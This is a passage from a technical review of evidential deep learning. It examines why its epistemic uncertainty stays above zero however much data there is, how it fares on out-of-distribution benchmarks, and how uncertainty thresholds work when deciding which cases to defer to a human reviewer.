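The curve could fall for two reasons other than increased knowledge. First, larger subsets allow more updates per pass, and more updates bring an unregularised network closer to a point mass. Second, flexible EDL, like MoDEX, reports the total variance of the class probabilities, which can fall as predictions become more confident even if the total evidence stays the same. Plotting total evidence against N, with the number of updates held constant, would show whether anything else contributes to the fall.

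Like MoDEX, Flexible EDL also tends to count an image's ambiguity as missing knowledge. Yoon and Kim show a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, for which their network outputs a distribution with one peak near each class. They interpret this as uncertainty between two plausible classes. But the two peaks represent a belief that the true label distribution for the image is either almost all 7s or almost all 9s. If labellers split evenly on such digits, the correct second-order distribution after enough data has a single narrow peak where each class has probability one half.

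### Evidence that never starts to grow

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) studies a different reason why evidence may fail to accumulate. When the network outputs almost no evidence for a training example, that example has almost no influence on training, whatever its label, because the signal that would correct the output passes through an activation function whose slope is close to zero. With ReLU, the slope is exactly zero once the last layer's outputs are all negative. With an exponential activation, the slope equals the evidence, so at 0.01 units of evidence only a hundredth of the signal gets through.

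They report that an evidential network with ReLU reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below a standard classifier. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller drop on CIFAR-10. With ReLU, Re-EDL's accuracy averaged 83.6% and varied by 6.1 points between runs. With softplus, a smooth alternative, it averaged 90.1% and varied by 0.25 points.

The remedy, called GRED, adds a regulariser that encourages evidence for the correct class when an example has little. This could remove one source of persistent uncertainty, since a network stuck in this way assigns maximum uncertainty to images it was trained on. It does not address the floor, which depends on where evidence stops growing rather than on whether it can start. Pandey and colleagues call their work "orthogonal" to research on whether evidential uncertainty is reliable, and that seems right.

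### Renaming the uncertainty

Liu and colleagues proposed Generalized EDL in May 2026, acknowledging that the epistemic uncertainty estimate does not vanish with unlimited data. The framework keeps the KL regulariser on all classes and makes two settings adaptive. The prior weight W is K when there is no evidence and approaches 0.5 as evidence accumulates. The evidence strength, which plays the role of ν, is 100 divided by a running sum of the average total concentration during training, with a minimum of 1.

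Neither formula contains the size of the dataset. The second also reduces the strength as training proceeds, which is odd. For ten classes the total concentration is always above 2.3, so the running sum passes 100 within 43 terms, and the strength then stays at 1. At a strength of 1, the target for an unambiguous CIFAR-10 image has a total concentration of 2.4 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.48.

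The trained networks cannot have been near this target. They were about 90% accurate, and their average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.046. A confidence of 0.48 would have produced a gap of more than 0.4. Either training stopped far from the target or the code differs from the published formula. In both cases, the Bayesian derivation does not explain the uncertainty the networks report.

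In ablations with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar, applying the regulariser to all classes lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 86.8%. The adaptive settings raised it to 90.8%. Liu and colleagues do not report an experiment with growing training sets.

They differ from the critics mainly in interpreting W/S as distributional uncertainty and reserving "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights. To support this interpretation, they show that W/S rises and falls with the mutual information and the variance of the same Dirichlet.

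That agreement is almost automatic. For large S, all three quantities are roughly proportional to 1/S, so they would agree just as well if S were a random number. The results on corrupted images are more informative. As Liu and colleagues added more snow or noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, all three measures increased, which suggests that the network gives less evidence for less familiar inputs. The disagreement within an ensemble changed differently, which they take as a sign that disagreement measures something else.

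If so, the evidential estimate can't replace an ensemble for judging whether more data would help. The new name also doesn't explain why the estimate has the value it does. Doubling ν roughly halves the estimate on familiar inputs, even with the same inputs and data, whereas a quantity that described the inputs would not depend on the choice of ν.

A permanent spread would be real under one interpretation, in which it reflects differences between cases that the input leaves out. For example, among patients with identical scans, half might have a 50% chance of a disease and half a 90% chance. The correct second-order distribution would then have two peaks however much data there was. But each patient has only one label, and 70% of the labels would be positive, exactly as if every patient had a 70% chance. The width of the distribution couldn't be learned from any number of such labels, so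 the width a model reports would still come from the training settings.

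## Benchmark results on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection only requires uncertainty estimates to rank inputs correctly, which they can do even when their magnitudes are wrong. This explains how evidential networks gained a good reputation on benchmarks even though their epistemic uncertainty stays above zero however much data they are trained on.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have mutual information of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 nats, and two unfamiliar images have 0.03 and 0.05. The unfamiliar image has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, where guessing gives 50.

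Adding 0.5 nats to all five values leaves the AUROC at 83, so this test cannot detect a permanent floor that raises every estimate by the same amount.

### Nine methods on the same images

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) compared nine methods, with either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images were street-view house numbers (SVHN), greyscale pictures of clothes, varied photographs from TinyImageNet, and test images from the familiar dataset damaged by blurring, shuffled pixels or altered contrast. Each test used 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images.

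The table gives AUROC averaged over five runs. The scores use mutual information, except in the last column, which uses the differential entropy of the Dirichlet. The "all four" columns average the results for the four unfamiliar sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, all four | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, all four | CIFAR-100, all four (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Distillation | 97.2 | 94.9 | 77.9 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
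| EnD² | 95.8 | 93.3 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 80.9 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Original evidential method | 96.2 | 92.9 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| Posterior Networks | 94.4 | 91.8 | 75.9 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Fisher-information EDL | 91.3 | 89.9 | 71.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| S2D | 89.1 | 87.8 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 50.5 |
| Prior Networks | 72.6 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Natural Posterior Networks | 17.8 | 20.0 | 56.4 | 48.7 | 54.6 |

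On CIFAR-10, Belief Matching and Bootstrap Distillation have nearly the same detection scores. But as the training set grew, Belief Matching's uncertainty stayed nearly level while Bootstrap Distillation's fell steadily. A user could not tell from detection scores alone which method's uncertainty falls with more data.

The best distilled network leads the best of the other methods by more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. When uncertainty is measured by mutual information, the lead grows from 0.5 points to 5. With differential entropy, the lead on CIFAR-100 is nearly 11 points. Shen and colleagues take this as support for their view that leaving out model uncertainty harms evidential networks.

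The results support that diagnosis only in part. S2D also distils model uncertainty, obtained from dropout, but does worse than most of the ordinary evidential methods. EnD², whose networks differ only in the randomness of their training, does about as well as Bootstrap Distillation, so resampling the data adds little here. The two successful methods also learn from the predictions of 100 classifiers, which could improve the features a network learns as well as its uncertainty estimates. Their lead is also not uniform. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, with mutual information as the uncertainty measure, Bootstrap Distillation scores 53.4, barely above chance, against 64.8 for Belief Matching.

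Prior Networks score poorly on CIFAR-10 even though they see unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 during training. Shen and colleagues attribute some of this to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, because removing it improved detection.

### A score far below chance

Natural Posterior Networks score 17.8, far below the roughly 50 expected from chance. In 82% of pairs, the network assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the CIFAR-10 photograph than to the house number, so reversing its ranking would detect the house numbers fairly well.

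The choice of measure matters because the same networks score 67.0 with differential entropy. Different measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image 40 units of evidence for one class and an unfamiliar image 7 units for every class. The total concentrations of their Dirichlet distributions are 50 and 80.

| Image | Total concentration | Mutual information (nats) | Differential entropy (nats) |
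|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one clear class | 50 | 0.076 | −26.2 |
| Unfamiliar, evidence spread evenly | 80 | 0.055 | −18.8 |

Mutual information ranks the familiar image as more uncertain, while differential entropy ranks the unfamiliar one higher. Differential entropy also depends heavily on how evenly the evidence is spread, so it can give a higher uncertainty score to an unfamiliar image that lacks a clear class, even when the total evidence is high. It is unclear whether this happened in Natural Posterior Networks, but a method can evidently pass or fail depending on which standard formula is applied to its output.

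### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors than as a way to quantify uncertainty. An ordinary classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of that sum. Energy-based detectors, introduced in 2020, treat high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

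Training adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

cross-entropy + τ · [ average of max(0, E − m_in)² over familiar inputs + average of max(0, m_out − E)² over unfamiliar inputs ]

where E is the energy, τ sets the strength of the penalties, and the designer chooses the thresholds m_in and m_out. The first penalty pushes the energy of familiar inputs below m_in. The second pushes the energy of unfamiliar inputs above m_out.

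Substituting α_k for exp(z_k) turns this into an evidential network. The predicted probability becomes α_k/S and the energy becomes −ln S. The other terms match as follows.

| Part of the method | Energy-based detector | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | exp(z_k) / sum | α_k / S |
| Detection score | Energy, E | −ln S |
| Level for familiar inputs | m_in | −ln ν, since S is about ν at the target |
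| Level for unfamiliar inputs | m_out | −ln K, since S is K with no evidence |

With ten classes and ν = 10,000, the two levels are −9.2 and −2.3. On this reading, ν is a threshold that someone sets to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so there is no reason to expect it to change as the training set grows.

The match is close but not exact. The energy penalty stops applying once a familiar input's total concentration exceeds ν, while the evidential loss also lowers totals that are too high. More importantly, only Prior Networks have a counterpart to the second penalty.

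On simulated clusters, Shen and colleagues found that Belief Matching could not distinguish regions with training data from regions without it. The same method scores 97.5 on house numbers, so its success there cannot come from the loss alone. A likely explanation is that an image network learns to recognise features such as fur or wings, and a picture with few of these features produces little evidence.

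A detector can also perform poorly because of the network's features. In a test of Posterior Networks with a two-dimensional internal representation, the density estimate correctly gave high uncertainty far from the training data. But the network placed the unfamiliar images in the same region as the familiar ones, where the density was high.

### Smaller λ and a simpler loss

If evidential networks work as energy-based detectors, detection should depend on how far apart the two levels are, and the Bayesian derivation of the loss should hardly matter. Shen and colleagues tested both predictions.

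First, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged AUROC over the four unfamiliar sets. Detection generally improved as λ became smaller. AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, so the improvement must come from less overlap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. At λ = 0.1, the target total for a familiar image is 20, twice the total of 10 for an image with no evidence. At λ = 0.0001, the target is about a thousand times the no-evidence total, so errors in the network's output are much less likely to make the two groups overlap.

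The same change reduces the target's mutual information for an unambiguous image from 0.19 to 0.00038 nats, with no change in the data. A developer who chose λ by its detection score would therefore choose the smallest available value, even on a small dataset, where it would produce more unjustified certainty than any other value.

The second test replaced each method's usual loss with a squared error between logarithms, the non-Bayesian loss also tried on the simulated clusters. Belief Matching, Prior Networks and both kinds of Posterior Networks detected unfamiliar images about as well with this loss as with their usual one on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

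This test shows that good detection is no evidence for the theory used to derive the loss. A designer could choose the same target arbitrarily, fit it by least squares and get a similar benchmark result. The test doesn't show that the target is unimportant, since both losses push clear images towards the same total.

### A less favourable benchmark

More recent results are less favorable. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, on 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10, and on random noise. The evidential network used a loss of the original type, with vacuity as its score. The table's three scores for the ordinary network all come from one classifier trained with cross-entropy.

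| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, distance to nearest training images | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Five-network ensemble, variance of predictions | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Ordinary network, energy | 83.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| Ordinary network, one minus highest probability | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| Evidential network, vacuity | 84.3 | 79.5 | 93.7 | 85.8 |

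The evidential network came ninth of the eleven baselines in the full comparison. The energy row is especially relevant to Shen and colleagues' reading because vacuity (K/S) and energy (−ln S) both rank inputs only by S, the sum the network computes before normalising its probabilities. An ordinary classifier already computes such a sum, and here that sum detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the evidential network's did, without training on energy levels or a second-order distribution.

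These results come from one training run per network, so the 0.8-point difference between the last two rows means little. When Ray trained a different detector five times, its average AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

The evidential network may also have been weaker than a typical evidential network. It used ReLU to produce evidence, and its accuracy was 82.0%, against 87.1% for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy with ReLU, and a smoother activation removed most of that loss. The gap between the evidential network's confidence and its accuracy averaged 19 percentage points, compared with 2 for the ordinary network.

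Shen and colleagues report a detection score of 96.2 for the original method on house numbers, while Ray reports 84.3 for a version of it on the same pair of datasets. The two implementations differ in the loss, the training schedule and the uncertainty measure, among other things, so one cannot assume that a score from one implementation of the method will hold for another.

### The defence that it is a useful heuristic

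Some users of evidential deep learning accept that its uncertainty estimates are the wrong size but defend the method as a heuristic. The July 2026 paper *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* takes this position, although its training objective favours a point mass. The model uses Beta distributions to describe how relevant each search result is and how likely users are to look at each position on the page. Training maximises the probability of the observed clicks, averaged over those distributions. This average cannot exceed the probability at the best single point, so the optimum is to shrink every distribution to that point.

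The paper nevertheless reports that its distributions capture uncertainty on previously unseen data. The argument for treating them as a proxy comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, 2022), a critique that examined why a regression method seemed to work despite gaps in its mathematics. It concluded that the method was "a heuristic rather than an exact uncertainty quantification". Meinert later co-wrote the paper by Jürgens and colleagues that found evidential uncertainty unfaithful.

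The defence is reasonable for someone who needs only a ranking and has tested it. Without such a test, calling the uncertainty a heuristic gives little reassurance. Both kinds of Posterior Networks were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs without seeing any in training, yet one scored 94.4 and the other 17.8 on the same images of house numbers.

### Comparing inputs and comparing datasets

OOD detection benchmarks test whether a trained network assigns more uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. A good score isn't evidence that the network's epistemic uncertainty about a given input would fall if it were trained on more data. For example, a network that gave every familiar image a total concentration of 10,010 and every unfamiliar image a total of 10 would have a perfect AUROC, whether it was trained on a thousand images or a million.

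A high AUROC is evidence that the output responds to the difference between the two sets of images, but weaker evidence that it measures lack of knowledge. In Ray's comparison, an ordinary network's highest class probability did about as well as vacuity, even though it mixes both kinds of uncertainty. These benchmarks also use images from other datasets, noise or deliberately corrupted images as their unfamiliar inputs. They don't test whether a network is more uncertain about a familiar kind of image when it has seen few similar training examples than when it has seen many, although an estimate of missing knowledge would be most informative in that case.

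Jürgens and colleagues note that most researchers use epistemic uncertainty only as a score for tasks such as OOD detection and active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. Scoring examples requires only relative uncertainty. But active learning also involves deciding when to stop labeling. To decide, a developer has to compare the model's uncertainty before and after the last batch of labels, and an estimate whose level depends on λ can stay the same however much the model has learned.

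## Using the estimates to decide when to ask a human

A system that hands some decisions to a human needs a rule for choosing which ones. The simplest rule is to defer to the human when the epistemic uncertainty about an input exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise to act on the system's own prediction.

We use epistemic uncertainty because it should indicate where a human can help. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, so asking a human wastes time. But a human may have watched tosses of a coin that the model has never seen, and their answer can become a training label. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for software agents built on language models. An agent can't settle which of two things a user meant by looking up more documents, and it wastes a question if it asks the user about facts they may not know.

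A threshold for asking a human therefore needs an estimate that is high when relevant data are scarce and falls as the model learns. Otherwise the system may act alone on cases it has learned little about, or keep asking just as often however much data it is trained on. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty matters when someone can postpone a decision to gather more information. It cites the proofs by Bengs and colleagues as a reason to doubt that a model can learn this uncertainty by minimising a loss.

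### An agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent whose requests for help provably die out. The agent learns from rewards in an unfamiliar environment, and a mentor, who may be a human, can choose actions on its behalf. The agent keeps Bayesian beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. At each step:

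1. It collects the most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. This reward is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward it would expect from following that mentor in that world.
4. It defers if the mentor's figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

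Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, an option the paper gives. If the mentor's figure is 0.8 and the pessimistic value is 0.5, the agent defers with probability 0.15. If learning raises the pessimistic value to 0.78, that probability falls to 0.01.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of the agent deferring to its mentor goes to zero. As observations accumulate, the models covering most of the agent's belief come to match the true world, so the worst case is no longer much worse than the truth. The agent's own plan then does at least as well as the mentor's. If the agent's belief stayed equally wide however much it observed, the worst case could stay low and the agent might never stop asking the mentor.

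The result doesn't establish how quickly the probability of asking falls, and it requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers. Nobody could run the exact calculation for a realistic set of models. The number of requests can also grow without limit even as the probability goes to zero. If the probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would make about 14 requests in the first million steps and would still make one occasionally after that. The agent's rule also compares expected rewards, unlike a plain uncertainty threshold.

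### One coin and one threshold

For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the table compares the Bayesian who counts labels with an evidential network at the minimum of its loss, using the usual Beta(1,1) prior. The threshold for asking a human is 0.02 nats of mutual information, which with two classes corresponds to a total concentration of about 25.

| Learner | Labels | Distribution | Mutual information (nats) | Action |
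|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.038 | Defer |
| Bayesian | 21 | Beta(19.9, 3.1) | 0.0206 | Defer |
| Bayesian | 22 | Beta(20.8, 3.2) | 0.0197 | Decide alone |
| Evidential, λ = 0.1 | 1 (heads) | Beta(11, 1) | 0.035 | Defer |
| Evidential, λ = 0.1 | Unlimited | Beta(10, 2) | 0.038 | Defer |
| Evidential, λ = 0.001 | 1 (heads) | Beta(1001, 1) | 0.0004 | Decide alone |
| Evidential, λ = 0.001 | Unlimited | Beta(901, 101) | 0.0005 | Decide alone |

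The Bayesian stops asking once the mutual information falls below 0.02 nats. This happens after 22 labels if exactly nine in ten are heads, and after 20 to 23 labels for any other sequence.

With λ = 0.1, the evidential system keeps deferring to a human however many labels it gets, while with λ = 0.001 it never defers once it has one label. The behavior changes at about λ = 0.046, because the fixed target has the same form as the belief of a Bayesian who has counted 1/λ labels. Except in a narrow band around that value, where chance variation in the labels matters, no λ gives a system that defers at first and later stops.

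### Needless requests and missed ones

Suppose the system faces 10,000 tosses of this coin and a human takes three minutes to answer each request. The Bayesian's 22 requests take about an hour. The evidential system with λ = 0.1 makes 10,000 requests, which take 500 hours. Nearly all of that work is useless, because the network already predicts heads and the human can't expect to guess right more than nine times in ten.

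The opposite error takes no human time, so it is easier to overlook. With λ = 0.001, the first label has a one in ten chance of being tails. If it is, the output is Beta(1,1001), which gives tails a probability of 0.999. The system then gets nine out of ten later tosses wrong while reporting 0.0004 nats of epistemic uncertainty. If it gets labels only by deferring, it never receives the labels that would reveal the error. A Bayesian who has seen at least 20 labels has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of favouring tails.

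Real networks don't reach the minimum exactly, and their estimates vary between inputs, so a threshold usually sends some cases to a human rather than all or none. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Shen and colleagues, average mutual information stayed nearly level as the training set grew, which suggests that the share sent to a human would not reliably fall. This evidence is not conclusive, because an average does not show how many images are above a particular threshold.

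*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) reports an extreme case from training an evidential classifier on CIFAR-100 without phasing in the regulariser gradually. Accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes, while the average total concentration grew to about ten million. At that concentration, mutual information is about 0.000005 nats, so the system would act on every guess under almost any threshold. Someone who looked only at the uncertainty would miss this failure, though checking the accuracy would reveal it.

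A threshold is also hard to set when the estimates are close together. At the fixed target for CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.0001, every familiar image has a mutual information between 0.00038 and 0.00045 nats, so a threshold of 0.0005 accepts them all and one of 0.00037 defers them all. A threshold within the range defers the ambiguous images, because familiar images differ only in their true label distributions at the target. The system would then be deferring because of aleatoric uncertainty, even though mutual information is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

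*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared several deferral methods on images. Small changes in the threshold sometimes made a method suddenly defer everything. Bayesian neural networks were particularly sensitive because their uncertainty estimates were very small.

### Deferring a fixed share

Sending a fixed share of cases to a human, such as the most uncertain 10%, avoids relying on the size of the estimates. Only their ranking matters, so a permanent floor that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which cases are sent. The human's workload is also predictable.

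But a fixed share cannot fall as the model learns. Suppose a model's error rate drops from 20% to 2% while people continue to review 10% of cases. Even a perfect ranking catches only half the errors at first, and once the error rate reaches 2%, at least 80% of the reviewed predictions are already correct. A fixed share also can't rise when more cases need review. If a clinic reviews 100 of its 1,000 daily scans and a new scanner makes 300 of them unfamiliar to the model, at least 200 unfamiliar scans go unreviewed.

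When a fixed share of cases goes to a human, the number of errors removed depends on the rule for selecting those cases as well as on the uncertainty estimate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested deferral on classifiers that label each pixel of an image. Reviewing 10% of pixels at random would remove about 10% of the errors. Selecting pixels by their Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty, with one threshold for all images, removed 14.7%. With the same uncertainty scores, a rule that also uses the model's confidence removed 38.6%. Changing the source of the scores as well raised this to 43.2%, so most of the improvement came from the rule.

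A cutoff on the score lets the number of referrals change when the cases change. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) set a confidence threshold at which a diagnostic agent kept about half its cases and referred the rest to a clinician. Of 71 wrong diagnoses, 67 were among the referred cases. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, the agent kept only 4.2% of cases, about a twelfth of what a rule that always kept half would have accepted. Even so, only 84.3% of the diagnoses it kept in that test were correct. The agent used a confidence score, not the spread of a Dirichlet, so these results do not show that an evidential network's uncertainty would respond in the same way.

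### Thresholds tuned on held-out errors

A developer can also choose the threshold using labelled examples held out from training. The developer sorts these examples by uncertainty, finds the cutoff at which the accepted cases have a tolerable error rate, and applies that cutoff to new cases. The absolute size of the estimates does not matter, as long as wrong predictions tend to have higher values than correct ones.

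Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested this on DermaMNIST, a collection of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes. They compared two evidential networks with a Dirichlet fitted to the predictions of 50 ordinary networks, aiming for a 10% error rate among accepted cases. The table shows the results on 1,002 test images, with error counts calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Deferred | Errors among deferred |
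|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, cross-entropy loss | 76.0 | 634 | 55 | 368 | 185 |
| Evidential, exponential activation | 75.1 | 559 | 48 | 443 | 201 |
| Dirichlet from 50 ordinary networks | 79.7 | 701 | 71 | 301 | 132 |

All three methods came close to the target, so a tuned threshold can work with an evidential network. But the evidential networks still deferred 37% and 44% of the images to the human, and about half of the deferred predictions were correct. The ensemble deferred 30% but let more errors through.

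The difference in workload is uncertain. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also trained 50 single networks with ordinary cross-entropy on a medical dataset and set the same 10% target for each. The share of cases accepted ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%, depending only on the training run. One evidential network's share falls inside that range and the other's falls just below it. Like MoDEX, these tests used the total variance of the class probabilities, which depends partly on how confident a prediction is, so they do not test epistemic uncertainty alone.

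If the developer retunes the threshold after each retraining, the human's workload can fall as the model improves. Once the model's overall error rate is below 10%, a threshold set to allow 10% error accepts every case. But the developer measures this improvement with held-out labels and uses the uncertainty estimate only to rank the cases. There must also be enough of these labels to measure the error rate precisely. With 100 accepted cases and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of three percentage points.

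A threshold can fail when the training settings change. With λ = 0.001, the CIFAR-10 target has a mutual information between 0.0038 and 0.0044 nats, so a threshold of 0.004 defers the more ambiguous images to a human. If a developer then lowers λ to 0.0001, perhaps to detect unfamiliar images better, all these values fall by a factor of about ten, and the same threshold no longer defers any familiar image.

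Changes in the data can cause the same kind of failure without anyone retraining the model. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports that errors among automatically accepted diagnoses became more common both when researchers hid radiologists' written conclusions and when they added atypical cases of a bile-duct cancer.

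Some methods come with a formal guarantee. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has a single label, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it chooses a human expert suited to the case. The guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with those used for calibration, which roughly means that both come from the same distribution.

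People can discover that a threshold has stopped working by auditing some of the cases the system decides alone. Audits take time, but doing fewer of them doesn't always reduce the total work. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a simulated fraud team could automate decisions only after gathering enough evidence that they were safe. On one dataset, when the team audited 5% of automated cases, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions because the evidence came in slowly. They reviewed 23.2% with a 10% audit rate and 37.6% with a 30% rate.

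None of these thresholds accounts for how good the human is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system defers when its expected loss exceeds the human's plus a penalty for asking. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of a certain kind of case, a clinician is wrong on 28%, and the penalty for asking equals the loss from a 5% chance of error. The model should then decide alone, however uncertain it is. Timing also matters, because a human can help less after an agent has taken a step it cannot reverse.

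The human may also be less reliable on the cases the system defers. A good threshold concentrates the model's wrong answers in those cases, and a busy clinician who sees a wrong diagnosis may accept it. *Evidence sufficiency assessment* therefore recommends hiding the model's diagnosis from reviewers by default.

### Selective classification

Shen and colleagues also ran a benchmark on selective classification, in which a model withholds the predictions it is most likely to get wrong. They used total uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the average prediction or by the highest class probability, because either kind of uncertainty can lead to an error. AUROC here measures how well these scores separate wrong predictions from correct ones, rather than unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

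| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 AUROC (entropy) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC (entropy) | CIFAR-100 AUROC (highest probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-information EDL | 88.2 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 89.4 | 90.3 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| Belief Matching | 88.7 | 90.1 | 54.3 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| EnD² | 89.4 | 89.8 | 65.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 |
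| Original evidential method | 89.9 | 89.7 | 62.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| S2D | 89.1 | 89.4 | 61.0 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| Posterior Networks | 88.4 | 89.2 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Natural Posterior Networks | 83.2 | 86.2 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Prior Networks | 85.4 | 86.0 | 57.9 | 80.8 | 81.8 |

Shen and colleagues write that the distilled networks have a clear advantage on this task, but their results don't support that. Fisher-information EDL, which is not distilled, has the highest AUROC on both datasets, although it leads by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the original evidential method also beats every distilled network when the score is entropy.

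Accuracy affects the human's workload at least as much as the uncertainty ranking does. On CIFAR-100, two of the distilled networks, Bootstrap Distillation and EnD², are the most accurate. Bootstrap Distillation misclassifies 35% of the images, and Fisher-information EDL misclassifies 44%. Even with a perfect ranking, a human would have to review at least that share of each network's predictions to catch every error.

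We can learn almost nothing about the epistemic estimates from these results, because entropy and the highest probability depend only on the average prediction. Natural Posterior Networks score 86.2 here, although their mutual information did far worse than chance at detecting house numbers. The benchmark fairly tests whether a system can identify its likely mistakes, but an evidential network could score well on it with a Dirichlet of any width.

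### Few tests of evidential deferral

There is little direct evidence on evidential networks that hand decisions to people. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki say that nobody had systematically studied abstention based on the variance of a Dirichlet. Their test used one skin dataset and no human reviewers, and it did not vary the amount of training data.

Researchers still propose evidential networks for this purpose. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses one to predict mental-health conditions and refers uncertain cases to human experts. As its threshold became stricter, the accepted predictions became more accurate and the experts' workload grew. This indicates that ranking cases by the network's uncertainty is useful, but any score that tends to be higher for errors would give the same pattern. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains an evidential classifier to reject images that an attacker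 has altered. It calls the total concentration a principled proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but it rejects images using the entropy of the average prediction.

Other recent work on deferral gets its estimates in different ways. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares ten deferral scores, including mutual information, all calculated from repeated sampled predictions. Several count only uncertainty about the classes where a mistake would be most serious. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a policy to predict, from a robot's state and the results of past interventions, whether human help would be useful. The policy can learn that help is no longer worthwhile without using an explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

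There appears to be no published experiment that trains an evidential network on increasingly large datasets and counts how often it would defer to a human at a fixed uncertainty threshold. The claim that it would keep asking a human therefore rests on the theory and on uncertainty curves that stay nearly level as the data grows.

### Testing epistemic calibration before deployment

Hoarau turns epistemic calibration into a test that a developer could run before deployment, for problems with two classes:

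1. Run labelled held-out inputs through a set of models, such as the members of an ensemble.
2. Group together the inputs that get similar predictions from all the models.
3. In each group, measure the squared gap between the fraction of positive labels and each model's average prediction, and average this over the models.
4. Compare the result with the variance that the models report for that group. The calibration error is the average absolute difference over all groups, weighted by their size.

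On simulated data, the calibration error of a random forest fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau did not test an evidential network.

Since the reported variance cancels out, the test measures only the squared error of the average prediction. The table applies the ideal version of the test to four possible outputs for the nine-in-ten coin.

| Output | How it arises | At a threshold of 0.02 nats | Calibration error |
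|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 2) | λ = 0.1, unlimited labels | Always defers | 0.0044 |
| Beta(9.01, 1.01) | The same, with prior evidence of 0.01 per class | Always defers | Below 0.000001 |
| Beta(901, 101) | λ = 0.001, unlimited labels | Never defers | Below 0.000001 |
| Beta(1001, 1) | λ = 0.001, one label (heads) | Never defers | 0.0098 |

The test would catch the network that became certain after one label, because that network's average prediction is wrong, so it is a useful check for one cause of missed requests. But the network with reduced prior evidence would pass even though it never stops deferring to a human, so the test cannot detect needless requests.

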